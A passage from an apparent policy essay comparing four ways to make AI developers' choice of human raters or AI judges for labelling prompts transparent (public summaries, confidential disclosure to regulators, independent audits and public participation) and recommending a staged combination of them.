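| Public summary | Which kinds of rater or AI model judge which kinds of prompt | Anyone | Some staff time, and hints about future products |
| Confidential disclosure | Full assignment rules and vendor contracts | A regulator | Legal work, and expert staff for the regulator |
| Independent audit | Whether the choice of raters changed the labels, and by how much | The auditor, with a public summary | Extra judgments, auditors' fees and privacy protection |
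| Public participation | What a sample of people want the rules to be | Participants and, if published, everyone | Recruitment, time and the loss of some control |

A public summary would be the cheapest option and would also help companies that build on a model. But readers would have to trust it, and a developer could comply with a phrase like "qualified experts" unless the rule required numbers by category.

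A regulator could demand more detail and compare it with the contracts without exposing trade secrets, but the public would depend on the regulator to do this. The European Union's AI Office can already request some of this information, though it may seldom have grounds to do so.

An audit is the only one of the four that would test the effects of routing. It also needs the most access, though Anthropic says it is giving METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, "employee-like access" to evaluate the safety of its systems. Fairwork (2025) assessed working conditions at the data vendor Appen between September 2024 and October 2025, and Appen made 15 changes, such as better access to therapy for content moderators. It still scored only 4 out of 10. In a separate report on online platforms, Fairwork (2025) counted 56 changes since July 2023, compared with 17 in the previous report. Some platforms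 might have made these changes anyway, but outside assessment seems able to improve a company's behaviour even without legal force. Auditors of routing would have a harder job, because they can measure whether a pool changes the labels but have no agreed standard for which pool is right.

Public participation could help set that standard, but it would not reveal a developer's current practice, and it is difficult to do well. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes $100,000 grants to ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, just to develop and test methods. Convening a representative panel also makes little sense for subjects on which every rater pool gives the same answer.

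It would therefore make sense to require a short public summary first, then audit the few categories where a dispute over values seems likely, and then consult a panel of the public where the audit finds that the choice of raters changes the result. The panel could decide who should judge those prompts, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic asked its participants to do.
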